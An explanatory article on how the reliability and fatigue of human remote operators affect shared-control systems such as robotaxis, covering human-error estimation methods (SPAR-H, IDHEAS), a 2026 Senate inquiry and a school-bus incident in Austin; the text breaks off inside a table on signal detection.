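# Human operator reliability and competence estimates in shared-control systems

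## Shared control and the people who supervise it

In shared control, a human and an automated system both influence what a machine does, at once or in turn. Robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and assistive robot arms all use some form of it. It suits jobs that software can do mostly but not entirely. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein calls a system semi-autonomous if it needs some human intervention to complete a task. The human, called the operator, supervises, advises or takes over from the automated system, on the spot or from a distance. An estimate of what such a machine can do therefore depends partly on the operator, and people perform differently when they are tired, busy or watching through a bad connection.

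Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* that "shared control" has no single definition across fields. In a car with steering assistance, the driver and the software steer together, and the car receives a weighted mix of their inputs, u = λh + (1 − λ)c, where h is the driver's input, c is the software's, and λ runs from 0 (the software alone) to 1 (the driver alone). Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, place this continuous blending at one end of a range that also includes a fixed division of authority, a split of the task into parts that human and machine handle in parallel, and a switch of control at set moments. Robotaxis rarely blend inputs; their software runs alone for long stretches, and the operator contributes in short bursts.

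### One robotaxi trip

A Waymo robotaxi is carrying a passenger across San Francisco and drives itself for most of the trip. It then reaches road works where the cones are in an odd pattern, and the software cannot determine which lane they close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses this example. The car sends a help request, which is a question or call for assistance that the system itself starts. An agent in an operations centre views live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and confirms which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane, or can draw a path for it to consider.

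While it waits for an answer, the software keeps driving and working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without assistance. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the sensor data and can reject it. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stops, then either resumes by itself or waits for a roadside crew to retrieve it. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue. Driverless trucks have a similar fallback. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

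The passenger may notice only a pause. Its length depends on whether an agent was free, how quickly that agent understood the scene, and how long the signals took to travel.

### The Senate inquiry of 2026

Much of what the public knows about these operators comes from an inquiry by the office of Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts who sits on the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee. On 3 February 2026, Markey wrote to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks; May Mobility, Motional, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which carry passengers; and Nuro, which develops driving software for other firms' vehicles. Each letter asked 14 questions, including how often operators step in, where they work, what qualifications they hold and how the companies protect the connection. Aurora and Waymo replied on 17 February, four others on 3 March and Tesla on 26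 March. Markey's staff also sent follow-up questions. The office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In an announcement that day, it also urged the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and said that Markey was drafting legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

The replies are statements by interested parties. Executives in law, policy or government relations signed six of the seven, and Waymo's head of operations signed the other. The replies describe rules, training and design intentions, so they are good evidence of what a company permits its operators to do. They contain very few measurements, and several companies withheld material as confidential, including how often operators step in, so they are poor evidence of how well operators perform. Waymo can point to one outside check, a 2025 audit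 of its remote assistance programme by the certification organisation TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of its sites. The audit compared training and practice with an industry guideline, so it could show that staff follow procedures but not how often they make errors.

Company statements also need careful reading. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) criticizes a statement on Waymo's help pages that the company operates none of its cars remotely and that a car "in autonomous mode" is responsible for its own driving. Koopman accepts that nobody is steering the cars remotely, but objects that a car that has just called a human for help is hardly in autonomous mode. Markey's report is also slanted, since it argues for regulation the senator already wanted. Readers can check what it repeats from companies against the letters.

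### Four operator roles

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mainly between remote driving and remote assistance. In remote driving, a person directly controls the vehicle's movement from a distance. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or answers about a particular event while the automated system remains responsible for the driving. The survey also includes remote monitoring, in which a person watches and can do little more than trigger an emergency stop. Within these categories, an operator may do any of four rather different jobs.

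Remote driving demands the most of the operator, who typically sits at a steering wheel and pedals, watches video sent over a mobile network, and sends back steering and braking commands. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it allows remote driving in service. Tesla's letter describes it as a last resort, used at low speed and from a standstill after every other intervention has failed. (An intervention is any operator action that changes, permits or stops what the system was going to do.) Waymo rules out remote driving but has built a tool that comes close to it, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at a fixed steering angle. Waymo reports that no one has used the tool outside training.

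An operator who approves a proposed action has less to do, because the software has already made a plan. Motional describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends its situation and plan to an agent. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. May Mobility's agents do similar work when a plan would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. At both companies, the software checks the road again before the car moves, so an approval allows the car to go but does not compel it to.

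Watching and overriding reverses the default, so the machine acts unless the operator stops it. A familiar example is the backup driver in a robotaxi under test. The operator has to notice danger without being prompted.

The agent who told the car about the cones was responding to its request for help. Waymo, Aurora, Nuro and Zoox all describe their operators' work mainly as answering such requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. An agent answers one request, returns to a pool and takes the next from whichever car sends it. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but the company writes that they take part in a decision only after a robotaxi requests help.

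All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office contrasts these assurances with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The incident shows that a wrong answer can get past the software's checks, but one case can't show how often this happens. Markey's office raises the possibility that a slow connection or unfamiliarity with US road rules contributed, but could not confirm it.

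Researchers describe such arrangements with levels of autonomy, which are rules for what the system may do alone and what the operator must do, approve or watch. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses four levels for a simulated robot that delivers packages. At the lowest level, a human performs the action. At the second, the robot needs explicit approval before it acts. At the third, it may act while a human stands ready to override it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. The level can change from one moment to the next, so the same robot might travel along a path unsupervised and need approval at the next crosswalk. The industry's best-known scale, from the standards body SAE International, instead classifies a vehicle's driving automation as a feature of its design. Robotaxi assistance doesn't fit neatly into Basich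 and colleagues' levels, because the car's software may act before the human assistant answers, or against the answer.

### Fatigue, workload and the link in each role

Fatigue probably impairs operators most when they only watch. Wang and colleagues collect findings that people with a low-level supervision task become bored and distracted, trust the automation too much, and need a long time to resume control in a critical situation. Those findings concern drivers inside their own vehicles, and remote staff may differ. A drowsy operator who receives a help request at least knows when to pay attention, but may still not look closely, and someone approving plans late in a shift can easily agree to a bad one. When a remote driver's attention lapses, the vehicle is immediately moving without guidance.

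The effect of workload depends on the operator's role. A remote driver handles one vehicle at a time, so other vehicles have to wait during busy periods. Operators who approve plans or answer questions serve many vehicles, and the requests form a queue that puts some pressure on them to hurry. Someone watching several machines has no queue, but their attention is divided, and an event they miss may leave no record. Task design can also reduce workload. Majstorović and colleagues describe a scheme in which the software computes several possible paths and the operator picks one, which works only if the vehicle's own perception and planning are still functioning.

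The quality of the link matters most when the operator controls movement directly. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between machine and operator, excluding the operator's thinking time. A remote driver sees a delayed picture, and the driver's corrections take more time to reach the vehicle. Majstorović and colleagues find that operator performance and vehicle safety in direct control depend heavily on latency and network stability. Delay does less damage if the operator clicks waypoints on a map or camera image and the vehicle plans its own path along them, although the result can be slow, stop-and-go driving. Approvals and answers tolerate delay for the same reason, provided that the vehicle can wait safely and checks the scene again before it moves. Even a correct override is useless if it arrives too late.

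### Ability, competence, reliability and availability

Four terms separate the machine's contribution from the operator's. Technical ability is how well the automated system performs a task without human help. Operator reliability is the probability that the operator gives the right response in the time available, under stated conditions. Operator availability is the probability that a suitable operator is free and connected when the machine needs one. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that the machine gets correct help in time. If an operator is available 90% of the time, and an available operator responds correctly and in time 95% of the time, that chance is about 86%. Competence is the level of autonomy with the highest expected reward in a particular situation, given how the operator actually behaves.

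Suppose two identical delivery robots are at the same busy crossing. A robot that crosses without asking its operator misjudges the traffic one time in ten and gets stranded in the road. It loses 100 points when this happens, or 10 points per crossing on average. Each robot could instead ask its operator for approval and, if the operator refuses, take a detour that loses no points.

Two robots have the same technical ability but differ in competence because their operators differ. The first robot's operator is alert and has little else to do. Waiting for the operator adds 2 points, and the operator catches nine of every ten misjudgements, which leaves 1 point of expected mishap. Asking therefore totals 3 points, compared with 10 for crossing alone, so this robot should ask. The second robot's operator is tired and has too many machines to look after. Waiting adds 6 points, and the operator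 catches only half of the misjudgements, which leaves 5 points of expected mishap. Asking totals 11 points, so this robot should cross alone.

The robot with the tired operator has the higher level of autonomy but the worse result, losing 10 points compared with 3 for the other robot. High competence in this sense can reflect either a capable machine or an operator who is little help, so it does not show that the system performs well. Basich and colleagues stress that competence belongs to the human and the machine as a whole. They add that it depends on the human's opinion of the machine, because a person who doubts a robot will refuse or override it more often. A competence estimate, meaning the current belief of the system or its evaluators about its competence, can therefore be wrong because of a mistake about either the human or the machine.

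### The Markov decision process

The crossing involved one choice. A delivery involves a long series of them, and each changes the situation in which the next one arises. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- A state describes the situation, for example "at the kerb, heavy traffic".
- Actions are the available choices: cross, wait, or ask for approval.
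- Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- Rewards are the points gained or lost at each step. Many papers count costs instead, which only reverses the sign.
- A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value V of a state s, meaning the best total that the machine can expect from that state onward, satisfies

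V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the average value of wherever that action leads.

Suppose the robot at the kerb loses 1 point for each minute it waits, the road clears in any given minute with probability 1/20, and crossing a clear road loses no points. If W is the expected loss from waiting until the road clears, then W = 1 + (19/20)W, which gives W = 20. Waiting is worse than crossing alone (10 points) and much worse than asking the alert operator (3 points).

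The operator affects this calculation mainly through the transition probabilities. When the robot asks for approval to cross, the next state depends on the reply. If the operator approves, the outcome depends on the robot's own chance of crossing safely. If the operator refuses, the robot stays at the kerb or goes another way. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) presents a model along these lines, in which a machine learns from experience how far it can act alone in each situation. Operator fatigue changes the probabilities even when the machine stays the same. If the state leaves out the operator's condition, the model averages the operator's good and bad hours into one set of probabilities. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) extend the approach in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* to allow for shifts in operators' behaviour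 during deployment.

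## Operator reliability as a probability that depends on conditions

Engineers usually work with the human error probability (HEP) of a task, which is the chance that a person fails at it on one occasion. The simplest estimate divides the number of failures by the number of opportunities to fail. If late answers count as failures, operator reliability is 1 − HEP, so an operator who gives the right answer in time on 97% of occasions has an HEP of 3%. Both figures hold only for one kind of task under stated conditions.

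A single HEP also doesn't distinguish between types of failure. An operator can fail to respond (an error of omission) or respond wrongly (an error of commission), for example by approving a plan that leads into a closed lane. An operator can also respond correctly but too late. Many analysts count late responses as omissions, but they should be counted separately, because a faster display or a shorter queue might prevent them without improving anyone's judgement.

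For a stopped robotaxi these differences matter more than the total. Suppose two agents each fail on 30 questions in 1,000. One of them leaves 28 unanswered and gets 2 wrong, while the other leaves 2 unanswered and gets 28 wrong. Both have an HEP of 3%, but unanswered questions mostly cost time, and wrong answers can set a car moving when it should stay put. (A question that no agent was free to receive belongs under availability, and counting it as an operator error would blame the staff for the staffing.)

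### SPAR-H: a base rate and its multipliers

Human reliability analysis, which estimates human error probabilities (HEPs), developed largely around nuclear power. A plant's risk assessment combines the probabilities that pumps, valves and power supplies fail with the probabilities that operators miss a leak or start the wrong pump. Serious emergencies are too rare for analysts to count these human errors directly, so they start from a general error rate and adjust it for the circumstances.

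The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one of the simplest methods for adjusting a human error probability (HEP) for conditions in a 2005 manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*. The NRC's later guidance for its own analysts divides the work into five steps: classify the task as diagnosis or action, rate the conditions, calculate the adjusted HEP, account for dependence on earlier errors, and apply a minimum value. The manual assigns a nominal HEP of 0.01, or one error in 100, to diagnosis (working out what is going on) and 0.001 to action (carrying out a known step). If a task involves both, the two values are added.

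The manual then lists eight conditions, called performance shaping factors, each with a multiplier for every level. Six of them bear fairly directly on a remote operator. Their multipliers for diagnosis are:

| Condition | Better than nominal | Nominal | Worse | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | extra 0.1, expansive 0.01 | 1 | barely adequate 10 | inadequate: certain failure |
| Stress | none listed | 1 | high 2 | extreme 5 |
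| Complexity | obvious diagnosis 0.1 | 1 | moderate 2 | high 5 |
| Experience and training | high 0.5 | 1 | low 10 | none listed |
| Displays and controls | good 0.5 | 1 | poor 10 | missing or misleading 50 |
| Fitness for duty | none listed | 1 | degraded 5 | unfit: certain failure |

The other two are written procedures and work processes, the latter covering matters such as supervision and communication.

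Judging from a screen whether a lane is closed can be treated as a diagnosis. Under good conditions, the operator is highly experienced (multiplier 0.5), the display is good (0.5), and everything else is nominal. The HEP is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one error in 400.

Now give the same task to someone with barely adequate time (10), high stress (2), a moderately complex scene (2) and degraded fitness, which in SPAR-H includes fatigue (5). The multipliers combine to 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which cannot be a probability. When three or more conditions are worse than nominal, the manual replaces plain multiplication with

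HEP = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1],

where N is the nominal HEP and M is the product of all the multipliers. Here that gives 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The formula looks arbitrary but has a simple reading: it multiplies the odds of error instead of the probability. Nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, and however large M grows, the odds never turn into a probability above 1.

Between the two sets of conditions, the estimated reliability of the operator falls from 99.75% to 33%.

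Because the correction applies only when there are at least three adverse conditions, adding a condition can lower the estimated HEP. An inexperienced operator (10) with barely adequate time (10) has two adverse conditions, so plain multiplication gives an HEP of 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. Adding high stress triggers the correction, which lowers the HEP to 0.67. It is not believable that more stress would make the operator more reliable, and the result shows how little analysts can rely on HEPs near the top of the scale.

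Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced many of the SPAR-H multipliers to an older handbook method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and found that the developers had filled the gaps with expert judgement. They call SPAR-H reliable and easy to use. Blackman helped to write the manual, which makes their claim that the method is reliable less trustworthy than their claim that it is easy to use.

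### Dependence, or why a second check disappoints

A company worried by an operator's 1% error rate might have a colleague confirm each answer. If the colleague also errs 1% of the time, and the two err independently, both would be wrong on one question in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement for one extra salary.

When one person checks another's work, their errors are seldom independent. An error by the first raises the chance that the second errs too, which analysts call dependence. If both watch the same video, glare that hides a flashing light from one also hides it from the other. Shared training can also lead them to make the same mistakes. If the checker already knows the first person's answer, agreeing takes less effort than looking again.

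SPAR-H takes its treatment of dependence from THERP. The analyst assigns one of five levels of dependence based on whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and in the same place, and whether new cues arrive between them. In the table below, P is the colleague's ordinary error probability, which is set at 0.01 in the last two columns.

| Dependence | Chance the colleague errs once the agent has erred | With P = 0.01 | Both wrong, per 10,000 questions |
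|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

At high dependence, a check can at best halve the errors, even if the colleague makes no errors when working alone. Even low dependence removes most of the hundredfold reduction in errors that an independent check would give. A teammate at the next desk who looks at the same picture a few seconds later is at or near the top of the dependence scale.

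Shared conditions can make two people's errors dependent even if they never speak. Suppose everyone on a shift has a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01 in 90% of hours and 0.3 in the other 10%, when a network fault blurs the video for all of them. The average HEP is 0.039. If errors were independent, two people would both be wrong on 0.039², or about 15 questions in 10,000. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3², or about 91 in 10,000, six times as many, and nearly all of these double errors occur in the bad hours. An evaluator cannot see this from the long-run average alone, which is one reason some of the formal models track the operator's changing state.

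### Predictions against real crews

The evidence on whether these numbers are accurate is thinner than their decades of use would suggest. In *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques* (1997), Kirwan had 30 British assessors estimate HEPs for tasks whose true error rates he knew from records. They used THERP or one of two other methods; SPAR-H did not yet exist in its present form. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% within a factor of three. An error of a factor of ten may be tolerable in a risk assessment that spans many orders of magnitude, but for an operator with an estimated HEP of 0.01, it means the true rate could be anywhere from one error in 1,000 to one in ten.

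The International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC supported, compared predictions of operator failure with the behaviour of fourteen working crews in simulated reactor emergencies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Teams of analysts, each using a particular method, predicted how often the crews would fail and why, without seeing the results. In the plain version of one emergency, a ruptured steam generator tube, nearly all the crews identified and isolated the leak in time. In a harder version, another fault masked the usual signs, and about half the crews failed to isolate the leak in time. The methods could often distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but their estimated error probabilities for the same task commonly differed by a factor of ten or more.

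That design could not show whether the methods or the people applying them were responsible, since most methods had only one team. A follow-up study with crews at a US plant assigned more than one team to each method. Teams using the same method still disagreed substantially, often because they made different assumptions about which cues the crew would notice, which procedure they would follow, and where they might be misled. Two analysts using the same SPAR-H multipliers can still get different answers if one rates the display as good and the other as poor, a twentyfold difference.

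Simulator studies also use too few crews to measure low HEPs, a limit that no method can overcome. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, the true HEP could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. The studies can therefore show that a prediction for a hard task is badly optimistic, but they cannot confirm that an easy task has an HEP of 0.001.

### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA (IDHEAS stands for Integrated Human Event Analysis System), addresses some of these complaints with a more detailed account of how people fail and a wider evidence base. As the NRC describes it, the analyst breaks an action into five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Each function has its own failure modes, and conditions affect each one differently. The NRC assembled data from nuclear operations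 and simulators, operations in other industries, published experiments and expert judgement, and used most of it to build the method.

SPAR-H treats time pressure as one more multiplier, while IDHEAS-ECA accounts for time separately. It calculates Pc, the probability that the person's thinking or action fails even with enough time, and Pt, the probability that the person needs more time than is available. The HEP is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

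Suppose an answer is useful for 20 seconds, and an agent's response times are normally distributed with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The agent will be late about 2.3% of the time. If the probability of a judgement error (Pc) is 1%, the human error probability (HEP) is about 3.3%. If the mean response time rises to 16 seconds and Pc stays the same, the agent will be late about 16% of the time and the HEP will rise to about 17%, roughly five times as high.

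IDHEAS-ECA also adds the effects of most conditions, where SPAR-H multiplies them. Three conditions that each raise the error rate fivefold would multiply it by 125 under SPAR-H, before any correction. Under IDHEAS-ECA, each adds 4 to a base of 1, for a multiplier of 13. The choice greatly changes the estimate for an operator who is tired, rushed and looking at a poor picture at once, and experiments that vary one condition at a time cannot show which rule is right. The NRC funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA combines conditions, through a literature review and interviews with developers of such methods.

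### From the control room to remote assistance

The NRC intended IDHEAS-ECA to cover situations that older methods did not, but its examples are still nuclear, such as plant shutdowns and the use of portable emergency equipment. Several parts of either method do not carry over to robotaxi assistance, including the base rate. SPAR-H's nominal error probability of 0.01 is for trained plant staff diagnosing an abnormal event with written procedures. A robotaxi agent may have only seconds, and must often judge a street scene for which no procedure exists. SPAR-H's credit for extra time would not apply either, because it requires more than 30 minutes.

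The list of conditions also fits remote assistance badly. It has no entry for compressed video, a delayed signal, or the loss of context when an agent joins a scene already under way. An analyst can put all of these under "displays and controls", but then has to choose between multipliers of 10 and 50 without any data from remote assistance. Engineers who wanted to use SPAR-H in the petroleum industry, which is much more similar to nuclear power than remote assistance is, concluded that its conditions, levels and multipliers needed new descriptions first.

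Operators' tasks also vary too much for a single base rate. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Confirming a lane closure is a different task and can go wrong in other ways.

The structure of nuclear-plant reliability analysis also works for robotaxis. An analyst still states the task and the conditions, separates slow answers from wrong ones, and asks what else fails when the operator does. The nuclear numbers can only serve as placeholders, but robotaxi companies need them less than nuclear plants do. A reactor crew may never face the emergency that an analyst is studying, while remote agents answer real questions every day, and a company can replay the video and mark each answer right or wrong. If reviewers checked a random 10,000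 answers and found 50 errors, the human error probability (HEP) would be 0.5%, with a margin of about 0.14 percentage points either way. Sorting the same answers by hour of shift or connection quality would replace the borrowed multipliers with measured ones.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

One wrong answer did become public in some detail. The main account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), presents its facts as preliminary. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

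A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's question. The NTSB, however, gives only the order of events, which does not establish what caused the software's uncertainty.

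In human reliability analysis terms, the agent made an error of commission on a diagnosis task. The agent responded, and the NTSB's account does not suggest that the answer came too late. IDHEAS's functions help identify what may have gone wrong. The agent may not have detected the lights or the stop arms, may have seen them and misunderstood the question, or may have meant "yes" and selected "no". The public facts fit all three possibilities, and each would need a different remedy.

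They also fit a range of conditions. An error makes every adverse condition more probable in hindsight, whether a poor picture, an ambiguous prompt, or a hurried or tired agent, but it does not show which one was present. The NTSB mentions no fatigue, workload or delay in its account. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has since added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. By September 2026 the agency had still not determined a probable cause, so attributing the answer to any of these conditions now would be a guess. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing the root cause before then.

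The agent's location in Michigan narrows the questions that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised about licensing and slow connections. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local licence. This agent probably held a US licence, though the NTSB has not said so. The agent's answer did not travel over an overseas link, so delay is a less likely explanation, although a domestic connection can still falter. Licensing may also matter less here than the Senate report implies, because the prompt was about what the agent could see and not about what Texas law required.

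The case also shows dependence between human and machine. The software can reject an operator's answer, but this check is likely to be weakest on the questions that reach a human, because the software sends a question when it is uncertain about the scene. If it could not tell whether the signals were active, it had little basis for overruling someone who told it that they were not.

The car might have moved even if the agent in Novi had not responded, because Waymo's software had its own history of errors around school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software fault that could let them stop for a school bus and then proceed. Waymo said it had fixed the fault by mid-November, but most of the incidents that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration identified came after that date (NHTSA, 2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering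 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. The NTSB has described an agent's part in the 12 January case but has not said whether an agent was involved in another Austin incident two days later.

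To turn this error into an HEP, an analyst would need to know how many such questions about school buses Waymo's agents have answered, a number Waymo has not published. The count of errors is also uncertain, because the same wrong answer might not have become public in a city without Austin's school bus cameras, which record passing vehicles. Koopman believes these cameras are the main reason that most of the reports come from Austin.

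## Fatigue and long shifts

SPAR-H multiplies an operator's error probability by five for "degraded fitness", whatever the cause of the fatigue. At least four different conditions are called fatigue, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of fatigue | Cause | Usual measure | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Hours awake, or a run of short nights | Slow or missing reactions | Sleep |
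| Time of day | The body clock, which lowers alertness before dawn | The same test repeated around the clock | Working at another hour |
| Time on task | Unbroken work on one task | Signals missed in each half hour | A break or interruption |
| Passive fatigue | Watching a system that rarely needs help | Time needed to take over, and quality of control afterwards | Something to do |

A 12-hour night shift spent mostly watching screens can cause all four kinds of fatigue at once, so accident records seldom show which kind was responsible. Most of what researchers know about each kind comes from laboratories, where they can vary one and hold the others steady.

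### Sleep loss

Sleep researchers rely heavily on the psychomotor vigilance test. For ten minutes, a person watches a small box on a dark screen and presses a button whenever a counter appears, at random intervals of two to ten seconds. A response slower than half a second is a lapse, or error of omission, and a press when no counter is showing is a false start, or error of commission. Lim and Dinges review two decades of results in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*. Sleep-deprived people respond more slowly in general, lapse more often, and make more false starts, and their performance declines faster over the ten minutes.

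Fatigue makes performance erratic, with normal responses and lapses following each other unpredictably. One explanation is that an involuntary drive to fall asleep competes with a deliberate effort to stay awake. Some lapses are microsleeps, a few seconds of real sleep. Tewari, Soliz and colleagues (2011) note in *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* that people often don't know they have had one.

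A half-second delay hardly matters when a robotaxi is stopped, but the longest lapses would matter. Lim and Dinges describe an experiment in which 14 healthy adults stayed awake for 42 hours and took a longer version of the test every two hours. Some began to miss the counter for 30 seconds at midnight, after 16 hours awake, and these failures peaked at 7 a.m. In another experiment, people spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Those who spent four or six hours in bed began to have 30-second failures after five or six days, while those who spent eight hours had none. Reaction times lengthened steadily in the five minutes before such a failure. A company that times its agents' answers might detect the same slowing, although street scenes vary in difficulty far more than a counter does.

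The best-known benchmark for fatigue is Dawson and Reid's 1997 comparison of sleep loss with alcohol. Forty people took a computer test of hand-eye coordination while staying awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, while drinking until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. Tewari and colleagues report that performance after 17 hours awake matched performance at 0.05%, and 24 hours awake matched 0.10%, which is over the limit for drivers in every US state. In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) criticize earlier such comparisons for neglecting the effect of practice and for how they measured change statistically. The equivalence is also specific to the test, and nobody has shown that misreading a street scene follows the same pattern.

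Dawson and Reid counted hours awake, which can differ a lot from hours at work. An agent who gets up at 1 p.m. and works from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. reaches 17 hours awake as the shift ends. A colleague on the same shift who got up at 7 a.m. to take children to school reaches 17 hours at midnight, with six hours still to work.

Reviewers disagree about which abilities sleep loss impairs first. Tewari and colleagues write that it affects higher-order thinking early and disproportionately, while Lim and Dinges argue that complex tasks suffer less because they hold a tired person's attention. The better evidence supports Lim and Dinges. In a 2010 meta-analysis, they found that short-term sleep deprivation had a large effect on lapses in simple attention, about 0.78 standard deviations, and an effect on reasoning accuracy too small to distinguish from zero. A tired operator is probably more likely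 to overlook a flashing light than to reason badly about one they have seen.

### Nights and long shifts

The body clock makes people sleepiest between about 3 and 7 a.m., with a smaller dip in alertness in the early afternoon. Its effect can outweigh that of hours awake, so people who have gone 48 hours without sleep do better in the morning than they did during the night before. After weeks of short nights, one ten-hour sleep restores performance for the first several hours awake, but performance then falls unusually fast, especially at night. An operator back from a day off could therefore pass a test at the start of a night shift and perform poorly by the end.

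Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, pooled accident and injury studies, mostly of industrial workers. Risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 27% higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour ones. It also rose over successive night shifts and was about 36% higher on the fourth than on the first. These increases are far below SPAR-H's factor of five. However, the workers studied were handling tools and machinery, and their injury rate is only a rough guide to how often operators misread camera images.

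Studies of doctors have found larger effects, but for longer shifts. Tewari and colleagues describe a survey of 2,737 US interns in which the odds of a car crash on the way home were 2.3 times as high after a shift of more than 24 hours as after a shorter one, and the odds of a near miss were 5.9 times as high. In intensive care, residents on a schedule that included such shifts made 36% more serious medical errors than those on a schedule without them. These shifts were at least twice as long as any that a robotaxi or truck company has disclosed, so the figures can't show what happens in the twelfth hour of a shift.

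Long shifts let hospital doctors stay with patients they know, a benefit that mostly doesn't apply to remote assistance. In New York, patients had more complications when another resident was covering for their own, so a tired doctor who knows the patient may be safer than a rested one who doesn't. A robotaxi agent usually starts with no knowledge of a scene and finishes with it in seconds or minutes, so little knowledge would be lost with shorter shifts, except among staff who follow a whole fleet.

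Military drone crews do work closer to remote assistance. Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed US Air Force crews on rotating shifts for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers* (2008). About 40% reported a moderate to high likelihood of falling asleep at the controls of an armed aircraft. The survey measured crews' expectations, not how often they slept or made errors, but it shows that responsibility for a dangerous machine is not enough to keep people alert.

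### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He built a laboratory version of the job in which a pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The observer's only task was to report these double jumps. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives their rate as 12 in 20 minutes, or one step in a hundred.

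Observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, then stayed near that level for the rest of the two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour urging the observer to try harder also improved performance sharply, but telling observers in advance to expect more signals during a supposed danger period had no effect.

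Signal detection theory helps separate the possible causes of a fall in detections. It distinguishes sensitivity (how well a person can tell signals from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person requires before reporting a signal). Suppose that signals and non-signals produce overlapping, normally distributed impressions whose means are two standard deviations apart, and that the observer's criterion starts halfway between them.

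| Change during the watch | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
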